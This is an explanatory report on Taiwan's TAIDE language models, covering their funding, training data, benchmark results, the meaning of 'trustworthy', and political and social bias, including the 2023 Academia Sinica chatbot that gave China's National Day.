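# What "trustworthy" means in TAIDE, Taiwan's government-backed language model

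## What is TAIDE, and what did its makers mean by "trustworthy"?

TAIDE, short for Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, is a family of language models that Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) has funded since April 2023. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it receives; ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. The models work mainly in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and focus on a few office tasks such as translation and summarising. Ministries, companies and schools can download the models, run them on their own computers and adapt them.

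The council first announced the project in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. At a news conference that June, the minister, Wu Tsung-tsong, put the budget at NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion (about US$65 million to US$98 million) and said this was small compared with what other countries were spending, the Taipei Times reported. University professors direct the work on the models. The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) supplies the computing power, a sister institute for science policy gathers and screens the training text, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) was assigned to evaluate the results. The team has never been large. According to *調查報告* (2025), an investigation report by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that supervises the others, the first phase had six full-time engineers and 32 part-time staff, and the second had two full-time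 engineers and 22 part-time staff.

The government gave several reasons for building TAIDE. The Executive Yuan's *Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE)* (2024), a statement from Taiwan's cabinet, presents a Taiwanese model as a way to keep the island's position in semiconductors as AI spreads. The NSTC's argument was about language. It estimated that Traditional Chinese made up less than 0.1% of the data behind OpenAI's models. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要*, a 2024 interview, Tsai Tzong-han, who convened the group that built the models, said that civil servants could not use ChatGPT for much of their work because they may not let internal documents leak. A ministry that runs a model itself need not hand its files to a foreign company, which is also a matter of trust, but the official explanations of the project's name give this little emphasis.

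### How the project builds a model

TAIDE's engineers start from a base model, one that another company has trained and released, because training a model from scratch would cost far more than they have. They first used Meta's Llama and have used Google's Gemma since 2025. A base model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and "7B" in a model's name means it has seven billion of them.

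The next step is continued pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, mostly in Traditional Chinese in this case, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true continuation more likely. Repeating this over a large collection of text moves the model towards Taiwanese vocabulary and subject matter. The project also added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to the set of units in which the model reads and writes, according to National Taiwan University's project summary, *TAIDE*. Without such additions, a model may have to assemble a single character from several fragments, which is slow.

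Further training does not erase what the base model learned earlier. Hou Yi-hsiu of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation told the Control Yuan's investigators that building on foreign pretraining is like teaching a foreign student, who keeps an accent no matter how long the lessons continue.

A model at this stage can continue a text but is poor at doing what a user asks. To improve this, the engineers use instruction tuning. They train the model on example requests paired with good answers, such as a long report and its summary, until it responds to new requests in the same way.

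None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true. The model produces likely text, which is often correct but sometimes fluent and false or unsupported, an error usually called hallucination. One common remedy is retrieval, in which a system searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question, so that it can base its answer on them. *Knowledge Retrieval Based on Generative AI* (2025) used TAIDE as one of 14 models in experiments with such a system, and National Chung Hsing University has built one on TAIDE for questions about farming. Retrieval makes hallucination less likely, but the model can still misstate a passage, and the user now depends on whoever chose the documents.

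### The releases

On its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, TAIDE lists the versions that the public can download. The main steps were these:

| Date | Model | Base model | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | TAIDE 7B (demonstration) | LLaMA | Summaries, translation, letters and articles |
| April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 | First public release, open to commercial use |
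| Spring 2024 | TAIDE-LX-13B | Llama 2 | Larger model for academic research |
| April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 | Preview version, finished in four days |
| February 2025 | Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 | Handles texts about 16 times as long |
| August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Gemma 3 | Better at office tasks and longer conversations |
| February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Gemma 3 | Extra training on Taiwanese text; fewer phrases that read like translations |

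Sources differ on the base model in the first row. The project's own *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists Llama 2 as the base of the June 2023 model. The NSTC's press release from the same day, which NCHC published as *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023), names the original LLaMA. The press release must be right, because Meta did not publish Llama 2 until July. The difference mattered because Meta had licensed the original LLaMA for research only, whereas companies could use Llama 2.

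### What officials said the word meant

The June 2023 release is also the fullest early account of the project's aims. Wu hoped that the model would perform "within ethical guidelines" and write the way most Taiwanese do. The council planned to build local language, values and customs into it, and to add "trusted" Traditional Chinese texts one subject at a time. The model could not yet block inappropriate responses, but Wu expected to demonstrate that ability, along with a larger model, by the end of 2023. MODA would evaluate the models "to build [their] trustworthiness".

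That last phrase could mean that MODA would check whether the models were trustworthy, or that the ministry's involvement would itself make them trustworthy. The release gives no test or pass mark, so the meaning is unclear. Near the end, it lists fairness, transparency and reliability as goals for the AI rules that the council hoped to help write, not as properties that the 7B model had or would have.

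By 2024 officials were talking more about what foreign models got wrong. In March, Chuang and Chen's *Taiwan develops AI model matching GPT 3.5, geared towards enterprise use* reported the NSTC's view that a shortage of Traditional Chinese text led international models to give biased or culturally unsuitable answers. When the Llama 3 version came out in April, the council told the Taipei Times (2024) that the programme was meant to tackle this "information bias" and take Taiwanese culture and values into account. By then, blocking inappropriate responses, which had earlier been promised, was a feature. NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024) lists it alongside multi-turn conversation but does not define "inappropriate". The cabinet's June 2024 statement uses the word "trustworthy" only in the project's name.

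The project also began promoting its use of lawful data around this time. Its timeline says the team obtained the training text for TAIDE-LX-7B legally, by negotiating with government units and private publishers. The reason the NSTC gave the Control Yuan was about legal risk, not the quality of the text. It said that copyright law was unsettled, so the team asked rights holders for permission one by one to reduce risk and disputes.

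Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (January 2026), one of the latest sources, makes the most ambitious statement. It describes the training on Taiwanese texts as a way to make the model's information about Taiwan "correct and comprehensive", and reports that within a year of the launch the model could answer questions about Taiwan accurately and completely. The article gives no test result for this, and the magazine is one of the publications whose archive the project licensed.

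Neither the NSTC nor the project appears to have published a formal definition of "trustworthy". None of these statements sets a standard that a model could fail, such as a maximum rate of false answers.

### Four senses of "trustworthy"

Without a definition, the best one can do is sort the promises in these statements into four kinds: trusted sources, accurate answers, harmless answers, and answers that fit Taiwan. Achieving one mostly doesn't achieve the others, though officials tended to mention several together as if it did.

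**Trusted sources** refers to the text used to train the model, and covers both whether that text is lawful to use and whether it is reliable. For example, the training data include a Tainan tourism site's descriptions of local attractions, which may be out of date even if the developers had permission to copy them.

Good sources help a model give **accurate answers**, but a model trained only on true sentences can still combine them into a false one, for example by giving one election the date of another. Finding out how often the answers are wrong therefore requires testing them, not just examining the training text.

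**Harmless answers** differ from accurate ones, because a true statement, such as a correct recipe for a poison, can do harm. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmlessness but be useless. The promise to block inappropriate responses therefore means little until someone specifies which responses those are and how many acceptable ones the project is willing to lose.

**Answers that fit Taiwan** must first use the right script and vocabulary. A taxi is a *jichengche* in Taipei but a *chuzuche* in Beijing, and a user in Taipei will notice the difference at once. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) discusses TAIDE among several Taiwanese adaptations of Llama and argues that clean, consistent Traditional Chinese output remains a key challenge for them. Even a letter in flawless Taiwanese idiom can contain a wrong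 figure. "Fit" also covers viewpoint. Taiwan Panorama's article moves from correct information about Taiwan to a "Taiwan-centric perspective" as though they were the same thing, but you can use a database to check who won an election, not to decide which perspective on Taiwan's political status a model should take.

### Not a Taiwanese ChatGPT

How much responsibility the project had to its users under each of these headings depends on what TAIDE was meant to be, and officials were fairly consistent about that. Wu said in 2024 that the government wanted a reliable model that companies and public bodies could build on, not a "Taiwanese version of ChatGPT". Chang Chau-lyan, the head of NCHC, told Taiwan Panorama that replacing ChatGPT "was never the idea".

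Some of the publicity suggested otherwise. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI是個資「幫手」還是「幫兇」*, an interview with the project's chief convener, Lee Yuh-jye, discusses hopes for a "Taiwanese ChatGPT" that could give the public more reliable information. Still, the early documents support Chang's account. Taiwan's National Audit Office described TAIDE in May 2023 as an attempt to provide a base model for others to use, and according to the June 2023 release, agencies and firms were expected to pick a version and add to it.

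This narrows the promise in two ways. First, TAIDE concentrates on five tasks: translation from Chinese to English, translation from English to Chinese, summaries, letters or emails, and articles. In translation and summarising, the user supplies the text, so an accurate answer is one that stays faithful to it, and a careful user can check that. Article writing is riskier because much of the content has to come from the model. Answering factual questions about Taiwan is not one of the five tasks, although Taiwan Panorama's article presents it as the model's great strength. That claim therefore needs evidence from outside the five tasks.

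The other limit on "trustworthy" concerns responsibility. If TAIDE is a component, whoever builds the finished product is responsible for part of the work of making its answers safe. In *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* (November 2026), Thian describes how this works at an elementary school in Tainan, where pupils practise Taiwanese and English with a chatbot that uses TAIDE for translation. Parents who trust the chatbot are trusting the university team behind it at least as much as the NSTC, because that team and its industry partners do the further tuning that makes inappropriate or off-topic responses less likely, and the team writes standing instructions that limit the subject and length of replies.

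The NSTC told the Control Yuan that TAIDE was not meant to replace commercial models or compete with them for market share. The investigators replied, in effect, that TAIDE was competing with them regardless of the council's intent. Commercial services need no setup, organisations rarely switch once they have adopted one, and many government apps had already drawn criticism for going almost unused. The investigators found it hard to justify cutting the number of full-time engineers from six to two, and asked the cabinet to reconsider whether TAIDE should continue as a temporary project. TAIDE faces competition even within government, where the Ministry of Digital Affairs runs a trial platform that lets agencies choose among more than 32 models, including TAIDE, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

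In April 2026, Chuang reported in *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development* that the NSTC, now under the minister Wu Cheng-wen, had reversed its earlier doubts about TAIDE and set up a task force for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The follow-up project of May 2024 had already included multimodal training. In June, NCHC began offering computing power and workshops to companies and teams that want to build on TAIDE, as CNA's *國研院國網中心推AI賦能方案與工作坊 助創新應用推進* (2026) reported. It would be a larger step for the task force to train its own foundation model from scratch, because every TAIDE release so far has inherited whatever Meta's or Google's model had learned before the Taiwanese text was added.

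## How did the project try to make answers accurate and harmless?

The TAIDE team relied mainly on training data. It chose and cleaned the text used to further train Meta's and Google's base models, then trained them on example answers. It built taide-bench to test the resulting models on office tasks, but the benchmark does not measure how often a model states falsehoods or helps with harmful requests.

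The model card for the Llama 3 version of April 2024, the description its developer published with the model, explains the method in detail. Hugging Face's *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF* reproduces the card alongside a compressed copy of the model. The first public release, TAIDE-LX-7B, had come out two weeks earlier. According to National Taiwan University's project summary, the team trained the 7B model on 41 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and the Llama 3 version on 43 billion. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a word, a character or a fragment of one. The team also added 24,720 characters and words to the vocabulary, which makes the model faster but does not add to its factual knowledge.

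### Choosing the text

The team collected about 140 GB of text for continued pretraining. It includes civil court rulings from 2013 to 2023, thirty years of reports from the Central News Agency (CNA), news from the private outlet ETtoday, and the gazette that records debates in Taiwan's legislature. It also includes reference works, such as the education ministry's dictionaries, a list of about 187,000 academic terms with translations, and CNA's database of foreign names in Chinese. The reference works target errors in wording. For example, a model trained on the name database is more likely to write a foreign politician's name as Taiwanese newspapers do.

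A reliable source can still contain false sentences. A court ruling records what each side claimed, including claims the judge rejected, and the gazette records what legislators said, whether or not they were right. Continued pretraining does not separate claims from findings. The model also went through this text only once, so it may have barely learned facts that appear in a single document.

The training text also goes out of date. *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption* (2025), a study of models for Taiwanese law, describes further training as a way to keep up with new statutes and cases, but developers have to keep repeating it. TAIDE's copy of the national legislation database runs to October 2023. None of the news sources listed on the model card goes past December 2023, so the training data for the models released in April 2024 probably didn't include the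 result of Taiwan's presidential election that January.

### Cleaning it

Before training, the team removed duplicates, web code, garbled characters and posts that were too short. This mostly helps the model write clean text. Removing duplicates also makes the model less likely to reproduce a passage word for word.

The project then deleted personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, so the model couldn't learn it from the cleaned text. But a court ruling may still identify someone by name or through the facts of the case.

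The team also removed "inappropriate content such as gambling, pornography, etc.," so the model has less of this material to imitate. The filter does much less to prevent the model from helping with scams, because a model can learn to write a convincing fraudulent letter from honest ones. The model card does not explain how the filter worked or what else "etc." covered.

This vetting applies only to the text that the team added. Meta had already trained Llama on a far larger collection, which nobody in Taiwan could clean. The added text includes English material from RedPajama-Data-V2, a very large dataset of web pages, along with mathematical texts and open-source computer code. The team probably included these to keep the model from losing its English, mathematics and programming skills while it learned about Taiwan.

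The web pages in RedPajama are hard to reconcile with the claim in National Taiwan University's summary that the project used only licensed data. The team negotiated with Taiwanese publishers one at a time, but it cannot have done the same with the owners of all those sites.

### The shortage of government text

The Control Yuan counted only 58 public-sector datasets in TAIDE's training material, 13 of them periodicals. Just two of the 58 were complete on the government's open-data platform, so the team had to approach one office after another for the rest. Of 186 government websites that MODA reviewed, four had waived their copyright, which would let developers copy their text without asking. CNA, which belongs to the public sector, wanted payment for its reports, while ETtoday was willing to provide its own for free. The investigators compared the situation to the Ming dynasty's supply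 lines, which consisted of countless short routes with nobody in charge of the whole.

The number 58 is a poor guide to the amount of text, since one dataset may be a short glossary and another may be years of legislative debate. But it suggests that coverage depended on which offices the team had time to visit and which of them agreed.

MODA offered about 1,692 more datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but the team used none of them. The Control Yuan criticised both sides for this. MODA did not know what had happened to its offer, and the NSTC had given it little feedback. The NSTC's explanation for not using most open government data was plausible, though. Much of the data consists of statistics and lists, which don't teach a model to write, and the team had already obtained some of the suitable text by other means.

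MODA has since built a shared collection, the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, which opened in December 2025 with 600 million tokens and a standard licence. According to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!*, the licence would spare developers the cost of negotiating each copyright separately. By December 2026 the corpus had grown to 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

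The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of those tokens, on subjects such as water quality and climate, so the corpus is much larger than it was but weighted toward environmental subjects. It is about 15% of the size of the Traditional Chinese text that TAIDE's team used for the Llama 3 version in 2024, though the comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently. The corpus came too late for the 2024 models, and TAIDE is not among the three users that 報新聞 describes.

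### Learning from another model's answers

For instruction tuning, the team trained models from the Llama 2 family to generate 128,000 pairs of requests and answers, on topics ranging from translation and programming to "Taiwanese values". It then trained TAIDE on the whole set three times. The stated aim was for TAIDE to answer in Traditional Chinese. Tuning can also teach a model to keep a summary close to its source, if the example summaries do so.

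A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its mistakes. If the Llama 2 model invented a date, the training made TAIDE more likely to give the same date. The card does not mention anyone checking the set. At a minute per pair, that would take one person more than 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work.

A sample letter on the card may show a smaller inheritance of this kind. It opens with a garbled Chinese version of "I hope this letter finds you well", an English convention. The team said it would later publish the 128,000 pairs, which would have let outsiders check them for errors. But TAIDE's Hugging Face page lists only two datasets, both of them tests.

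### What taide-bench measures

The older of those tests, TAIDE-14-tasks, dates from October 2023 and has 140 items, which suggests ten for each of 14 tasks. The newer one is taide-bench, with 500 questions on the five office tasks. The card gives these scores, apparently out of ten:

| Model | Average | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Summaries | Articles | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
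| TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat | 8.263 | 7.165 | 7.685 | 7.720 | 9.635 | 9.110 |
| Llama 3 TAIDE 8B | 8.620 | 7.770 | 8.280 | 8.495 | 9.605 | 8.950 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.676 | 8.880 | 8.810 | 7.450 | 9.490 | 8.750 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.424 | 6.075 | 4.475 | 5.905 | 2.625 | 3.040 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.152 | 6.975 | 6.375 | 6.795 | 2.625 | 2.990 |

TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat averaged 8.263 across the five tasks, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then used in the free version of ChatGPT, averaged 8.676. Tsai Tzong-han, who led the work on the models, told the Taiwan FactCheck Center in 2024 that TAIDE was close to GPT-3.5 on the five tasks and good enough for commercial use. The averages support the first claim, but the results varied by task. TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat was slightly ahead on summaries, articles and letters, and behind on translation by 1.7 points into English and 1.1 into Chinese.

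TAIDE scored 8.263, compared with 4.424 for Llama 2 7B, and about two-thirds of the gain comes from articles and letters. Llama 2 scored around 3 or less on these at every size, and the 70B model did no better than the 7B. If the problem had been a lack of knowledge, the larger model should have done better. A more likely explanation is that Llama 2 often replied in English or in poor Chinese, in which case much of TAIDE's improvement came from learning to reply in the right language. That helps a civil servant who needs a letter, but it isn't the same as getting facts right.

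The copied card does not name the grader. Developers often use a stronger language model to grade answers. The makers of Llama-3-Taiwan, another Taiwanese adaptation of Llama, used GPT-4 to grade their model's answers in a test of Chinese conversation, according to Hugging Face's *Llama-3-Taiwan-70B*. A human or machine grader who gives a summary one overall mark can easily miss a false detail. To measure hallucination, the grader would have to split each answer into separate claims, check each one against the source or a reliable reference, and report the share that fails.

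One of the card's own examples contains such an error. The Llama 3 version's summary of a news report on tax credits for chip makers and other technology companies says that the government had negotiated the details with businesses. In the original report, the economics ministry had been negotiating with the finance ministry, and further discussion with industry was still to come. The rest of the summary is fluent and mostly faithful, so a reader without the original would have little reason to doubt the claim about businesses.

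The sample letter has a similar problem. The request for advertising ideas doesn't specify what the new product is, but the model suggests free tastings and a place on restaurant menus, which only make sense for food or drink.

Users sometimes want a model to invent details. When asked for a school essay about an old photograph, the model made up grandparents in a rice field and a fire that destroyed the family home. A grader could fairly give that essay a high mark, but made-up details in a briefing for a minister would be hallucination. A single score for "articles" does not show whether a model invents details only when the task calls for it.

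### Tests by outsiders

The developers of Llama-3-Taiwan also ran the Llama 3 version of TAIDE through several tests in 2024. Their table on Hugging Face includes these results, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | TMLU | Taiwan Truthful QA | Taiwanese law | TMMLU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 TAIDE 8B | 47.30 | 50.79 | 37.80 | 39.03 |
| Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct | 55.81 | 46.83 | 35.89 | 43.38 |
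| Llama-3-Taiwan 8B Instruct | 59.50 | 61.11 | 53.11 | 52.28 |
| GPT-4o | 65.56 | 76.98 | 53.59 | – |

TAIDE did worse than Meta's own model of the same size on two broad tests of subject knowledge, TMLU and TMMLU+, even though it had been trained on 43 billion extra tokens of Traditional Chinese. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced TMLU, which was designed for Taiwanese Mandarin and tests knowledge and reasoning in 37 subjects, from middle-school to professional level.

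One possible reason is that training on new text can overwrite some of what a model knew before. Another is that Meta's Instruct model had also gone through Meta's own tuning, which may have made it better at answering exam questions. Llama-3-Taiwan 8B beat Meta's model on all four tests, so adapting a model to Taiwan does not have to lower its scores this much. That result should be treated with some caution because Yen-Ting Lin both published Llama-3-Taiwan and co-wrote TMLU, but he had no obvious reason to favour Meta's model over TAIDE.

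TAIDE scored higher than Meta's model on Taiwanese law and on Taiwan Truthful QA, which the table describes as a test of local knowledge, but both leads are so small that they could easily be luck. The percentages in the Truthful QA column all fit a test of 126 questions, which would mean TAIDE answered 64 correctly and Meta's model 59. The law column fits 209 questions, which would mean 79 correct answers for TAIDE and 75 for Meta's model.

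TAIDE's absolute score is more informative. It got about half of the Truthful QA questions wrong, while GPT-4o got about a quarter wrong. TAIDE's error rate in everyday use may be lower, because test questions are usually harder than everyday requests and a user who asks for a summary supplies the facts. Still, the score is a reason to be wary of using the 2024 model as a reference work on Taiwan.

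In November 2024 the NSTC gave the Control Yuan a more favorable account, saying that TAIDE's 8B model came close to Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B on the five office tasks and scored far above Llama 3 8B for accuracy. The Control Yuan's report does not include the scores or the NSTC's method for measuring accuracy. Both accounts could be true, because a model can improve at office tasks while getting worse at exams.

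These results are out of date, because TAIDE has since changed its base model and GPT-3.5 is no longer a useful standard. The *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* says the February 2026 model has a much better grasp of Taiwan's culture, geography and history, but gives no score to support this. The test data on TAIDE's Hugging Face page has not changed since April 2024.

### Harmful requests

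Officials had promised that TAIDE would block inappropriate responses, and by 2024 NCHC was listing this as a feature. The model card says little about how the blocking worked. Its lists of features and tuning topics do not mention refusing harmful requests, though some examples of this may have come under "Taiwanese values". The team also could not count on inheriting Meta's work on refusals, because Meta puts most of that work into its Instruct models and the card lists the plain Llama 3 8B as TAIDE's starting point.

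The team also had very little time to test the Llama 3 version, completing both training and "basic testing" within four days, according to the project's timeline. Yang's *NSTC releases new AI language model* reports that the NSTC praised this speed. Four days may be enough to run 500 office tasks, but a thorough harm test takes longer because testers have to try to trick the model, developers have to fix the problems found, and the testers have to try again. The project did call this version a preview.

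A harm test for Taiwan would send the model dangerous requests worded the way Taiwanese users would word them, such as a request for a text message posing as a local bank, and count how often it complied. It would also need innocent requests that look suspicious, such as a teacher asking how these scams work, to catch a model that refuses too much. The team had little existing work to draw on, since even in March 2026 *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* described safety tests and safety models for Taiwanese Mandarin as largely unexplored. But there was a local precedent for publishing some safety results. According to the same paper, MediaTek Research included an analysis of toxic and biased output in its 2023 work on BLOOM-zh, a model adapted to Traditional Chinese.

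Another option is to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, is a separate language model that classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe. The card leaves precautions like this to whoever uses TAIDE. Its disclaimer recommends additional security measures before use, warns that answers may contain incorrect information, and says "Users are advised not to fully trust the responses." It also warns people who download the compressed version, which needs less memory, that compression may affect performance and cause unforeseen problems.

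Such disclaimers are common, but this one left many people to do a lot of their own accuracy checks. NCHC counted more than 6,000 downloads of TAIDE-LX-7B in less than two weeks. The uses shown at a May 2024 presentation included customer service at a bank, according to AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*. A bank that took the disclaimer seriously would have to test how often the model misstated a fee or a deadline from the bank's own documents.

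## Whose norms does TAIDE follow on politics, culture and bias?

TAIDE's makers wanted to correct a mainland Chinese slant in foreign models. They used Taiwanese text and tuning examples on "Taiwanese values". That phrase appears in the project's slides and on its 2024 model card without a definition, so the norms they wanted TAIDE to follow are much less clear than the slant they wanted to remove.

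### How much of the Chinese text comes from China?

Chang Chau-lyan, the head of NCHC, told Taiwan Panorama that 90% of the Chinese-language text in mainstream international models comes from China. The article gives no source for the figure, but other estimates are higher. The NSTC told the Control Yuan that Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, makes up no more than 2% of the data behind OpenAI's models, and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. At those upper limits, about 95% of the Chinese text would be Simplified. Lee Yuh-jye, TAIDE's chief convener, told the same inquiry that Chinese was about 2% of the training data at OpenAI and Meta, and that Taiwan accounted for about 1% of the Chinese portion.

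None of these figures is a measurement. Script is only a rough guide to origin, since Singapore also uses Simplified characters and Hong Kong also uses Traditional ones. Still, 90% is believable and may be too low.

Chang also said that a foreign chatbot "inevitably" answers questions about Taiwan from a Chinese perspective. That doesn't follow, because by the same estimates about 98% of the training text isn't Chinese. Chien Lee-feng, an industry member of the cabinet's Smart Nation task force, warned in government meetings that English material shapes ChatGPT's answers to Chinese questions, so that they become heavily Americanised without users noticing. Tsai Tzong-han, who led the work on TAIDE's models, similarly told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that much local culture would disappear if everyone relied on one American company's product. The same answer can contain both mainland vocabulary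 and American assumptions.

Beijing's view turns up in American models. In October 2025 a Taipei Times columnist asked Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, and Qwen, made by China's Alibaba, why the Qing dynasty was not Chinese. Both answers followed Beijing's standard history, and Grok's included a warning that questioning it could undermine a narrative "central to the 'one China' principle". This was one person's trial with a leading question, and many historians outside China also call the Qing a Chinese dynasty. But the reference to the one-China principle in Grok's answer probably came from mainland text.

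Models made in China differ because their slant is partly required by law. Global Voices reported that Chinese rules introduced in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* (2025) describes the Chinese model DeepSeek's answers on Taiwan and the Uyghurs as closely aligned with Communist Party positions. More Taiwanese text on the web would not change these legal requirements, but a Taiwanese model gives people an alternative.

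### The chatbot that celebrated the wrong National Day

The argument became a prominent political issue in October 2023 because of a chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b. A researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a trial version online, and the academy took it down within days. Ting and Chung (2023) reported in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* that when a user asked "When is National Day?", the chatbot answered 1 October, the date of China's National Day; Taiwan's is 10 October. Users said it also gave China's national anthem and answered questions about the constitution by referring to China's. According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023), it named Xi Jinping as the national leader and gave its nationality as Chinese.

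The chatbot was not a TAIDE model. Academia Sinica said that it was unrelated to TAIDE and that individual researchers had made it, not as an official product. They had wanted to improve Llama 2's Traditional Chinese, and the chatbot could generate analyses of people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge said that the team had not designed it for questions about the anthem and National Day.

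Most of the questions that caused trouble don't name a country. "National Day" means the national day of the speaker's country, and a model can infer which country that is only from its training text and the conversation. If most of its examples come from the mainland, it will probably answer 1 October.

Accounts differ on where the mainland text came from. Ting and Chung list Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project, a collection of example requests and answers. Global Voices reported that the researcher converted that project's data and a second dataset from Simplified to Traditional characters. Radio Free Asia adds that the chatbot drew partly on Atom-7b, a mainland adaptation of Llama 2. But Lee Yuh-jye told the Taipei Times (2023) that the problem was Chinese web content the chatbot had absorbed through Llama 2 itself.

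One of the chatbot's answers counts against Lee's explanation. When asked who made it, the chatbot named a laboratory at Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Ordinary web pages are unlikely to teach a model to introduce itself that way, but sample dialogues from a mainland chatbot easily could. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the web as a whole than many people thought, and is better evidence that developers need to check their tuning examples.

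It also showed the limits of a common precaution. Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told the Taipei Times that Taiwanese researchers either convert Simplified characters to Traditional ones or leave out material from China altogether. Conversion changes the script but not the content, including the 1 October date. Leaving the material out keeps out its viewpoint, but Huang warned that this may leave too little data and make hallucination worse. A project that promises both accuracy and a Taiwanese perspective therefore has to trade one against the other.

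Politicians from both main parties treated the episode as a security matter. Fan Yun, a lawmaker from the then-governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), called it an issue of "cognitive warfare". Sean Liao of the Kuomintang (KMT), which is friendlier to Beijing, feared that mainland data was entering Taiwan's systems unnoticed and called this riskier than TikTok. Chinese state media seemed to enjoy the episode, judging by the Global Times headline *Taiwan 'self-developed' AI language model says 'the island belongs to China'* (2023). Academia Sinica promised an audit mechanism, and the Control Yuan opened the inquiry that later criticised how the government had supported TAIDE.

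The chatbot gave TAIDE's supporters an example anyone could understand, and Lee said it showed that Taiwan needed a domestic model. TAIDE was already six months old by then, so the chatbot wasn't the reason for the project.

### What TAIDE did about viewpoint

TAIDE's main remedy was to continue pretraining on Taiwanese sources, such as news reports and the legislature's gazette. This makes "the president" or "National Day" more likely to mean Taiwan's. It doesn't necessarily give the model one party's opinions, because the gazette records legislators from every party and the thirty years of CNA reports cover presidents from both the KMT and the DPP. But the collection also contains a lot of official writing, so the model may repeat ministries' wording on disputed subjects.

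The second remedy, tuning on "Taiwanese values", is much harder to judge. A slide deck that TAIDE prepared after its first public release lists those values as a training goal, alongside Taiwanese usage, knowledge and culture, and includes an item called "Taiwan values alignment". The slides give concrete goals for culture, such as handling puns and sentences that mix Chinese and English, and recognising Taiwanese plants, food and folk customs in photographs. They give no such examples for values and don't name anyone who chose them. Official publicity is no more specific, and Yang reported only that the Llama 3 version came "embedded with Taiwanese cultural values".

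TAIDE's Hugging Face page does not include the tuning examples, which would answer many of these questions. Llama 2 models generated the examples, so the sample answers about Taiwanese values probably came from an adapted American model. Any written guidance the team gave that model on politics would be the closest thing to a statement of TAIDE's norms.

The February 2026 release had further training on Taiwanese culture, history and usage. That should help with knowledge and style, but even if the model gets the history of relations with China right, its developers still have to decide how it should answer when someone asks whether Taiwan is a country.

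Reporters quoted specific answers from the Academia Sinica chatbot, but coverage of TAIDE has been much less specific. Taiwan Panorama praises the model's answers about Taiwan, and Global Voices suggests that tools built on it can better resist political bias and propaganda. Neither article quotes an answer about sovereignty, the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or Taiwan's parties, so neither shows how TAIDE handles those topics.

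The evidence that TAIDE fits Taiwan is better for language. Thian reported that the team behind the chatbot at the Tainan elementary school first tried a translation model from Meta, but it handled Taiwanese cultural expressions in the school's materials poorly.

### Prejudice within Taiwan

A model could give the right date for National Day and still repeat the stereotype that Hakka people, one of Taiwan's ethnic groups, are stingy. Getting the date wrong would be viewpoint bias, while repeating the stereotype is social bias. Training on Taiwanese text to reduce viewpoint bias may worsen social bias, because that text contains Taiwanese stereotypes.

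Hsieh's 2024 master's thesis at National Central University, *Assessing Social Bias in Large Language Models through a Taiwanese Cultural Lens*, presents a test for this. It belongs to the same line of research as the university's TWBias benchmark. Hsieh collected sentences containing stereotypes about gender and Taiwanese ethnic groups, sorted the stereotypes into types such as personality and culture, and labelled which sentences used abusive language.

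The test relies on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens, the standard formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i, given the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A simple bias test takes a sentence such as "Hakka people are stingy", swaps in another group's name, and compares the two perplexities. If the stereotyped versions have consistently lower perplexity across many sentences, the model has learned the association.

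Hsieh averaged perplexity over the sentences and put each one inside a prompt, because scoring bare sentences can exaggerate the bias that users would meet in practice. Even so, low perplexity means that a sentence is likely under the model, and tuning may still stop the model from writing it. Hsieh also proposed detecting bias in a body of text by training a model further on it and measuring the change, which would be a useful check on TAIDE's sources.

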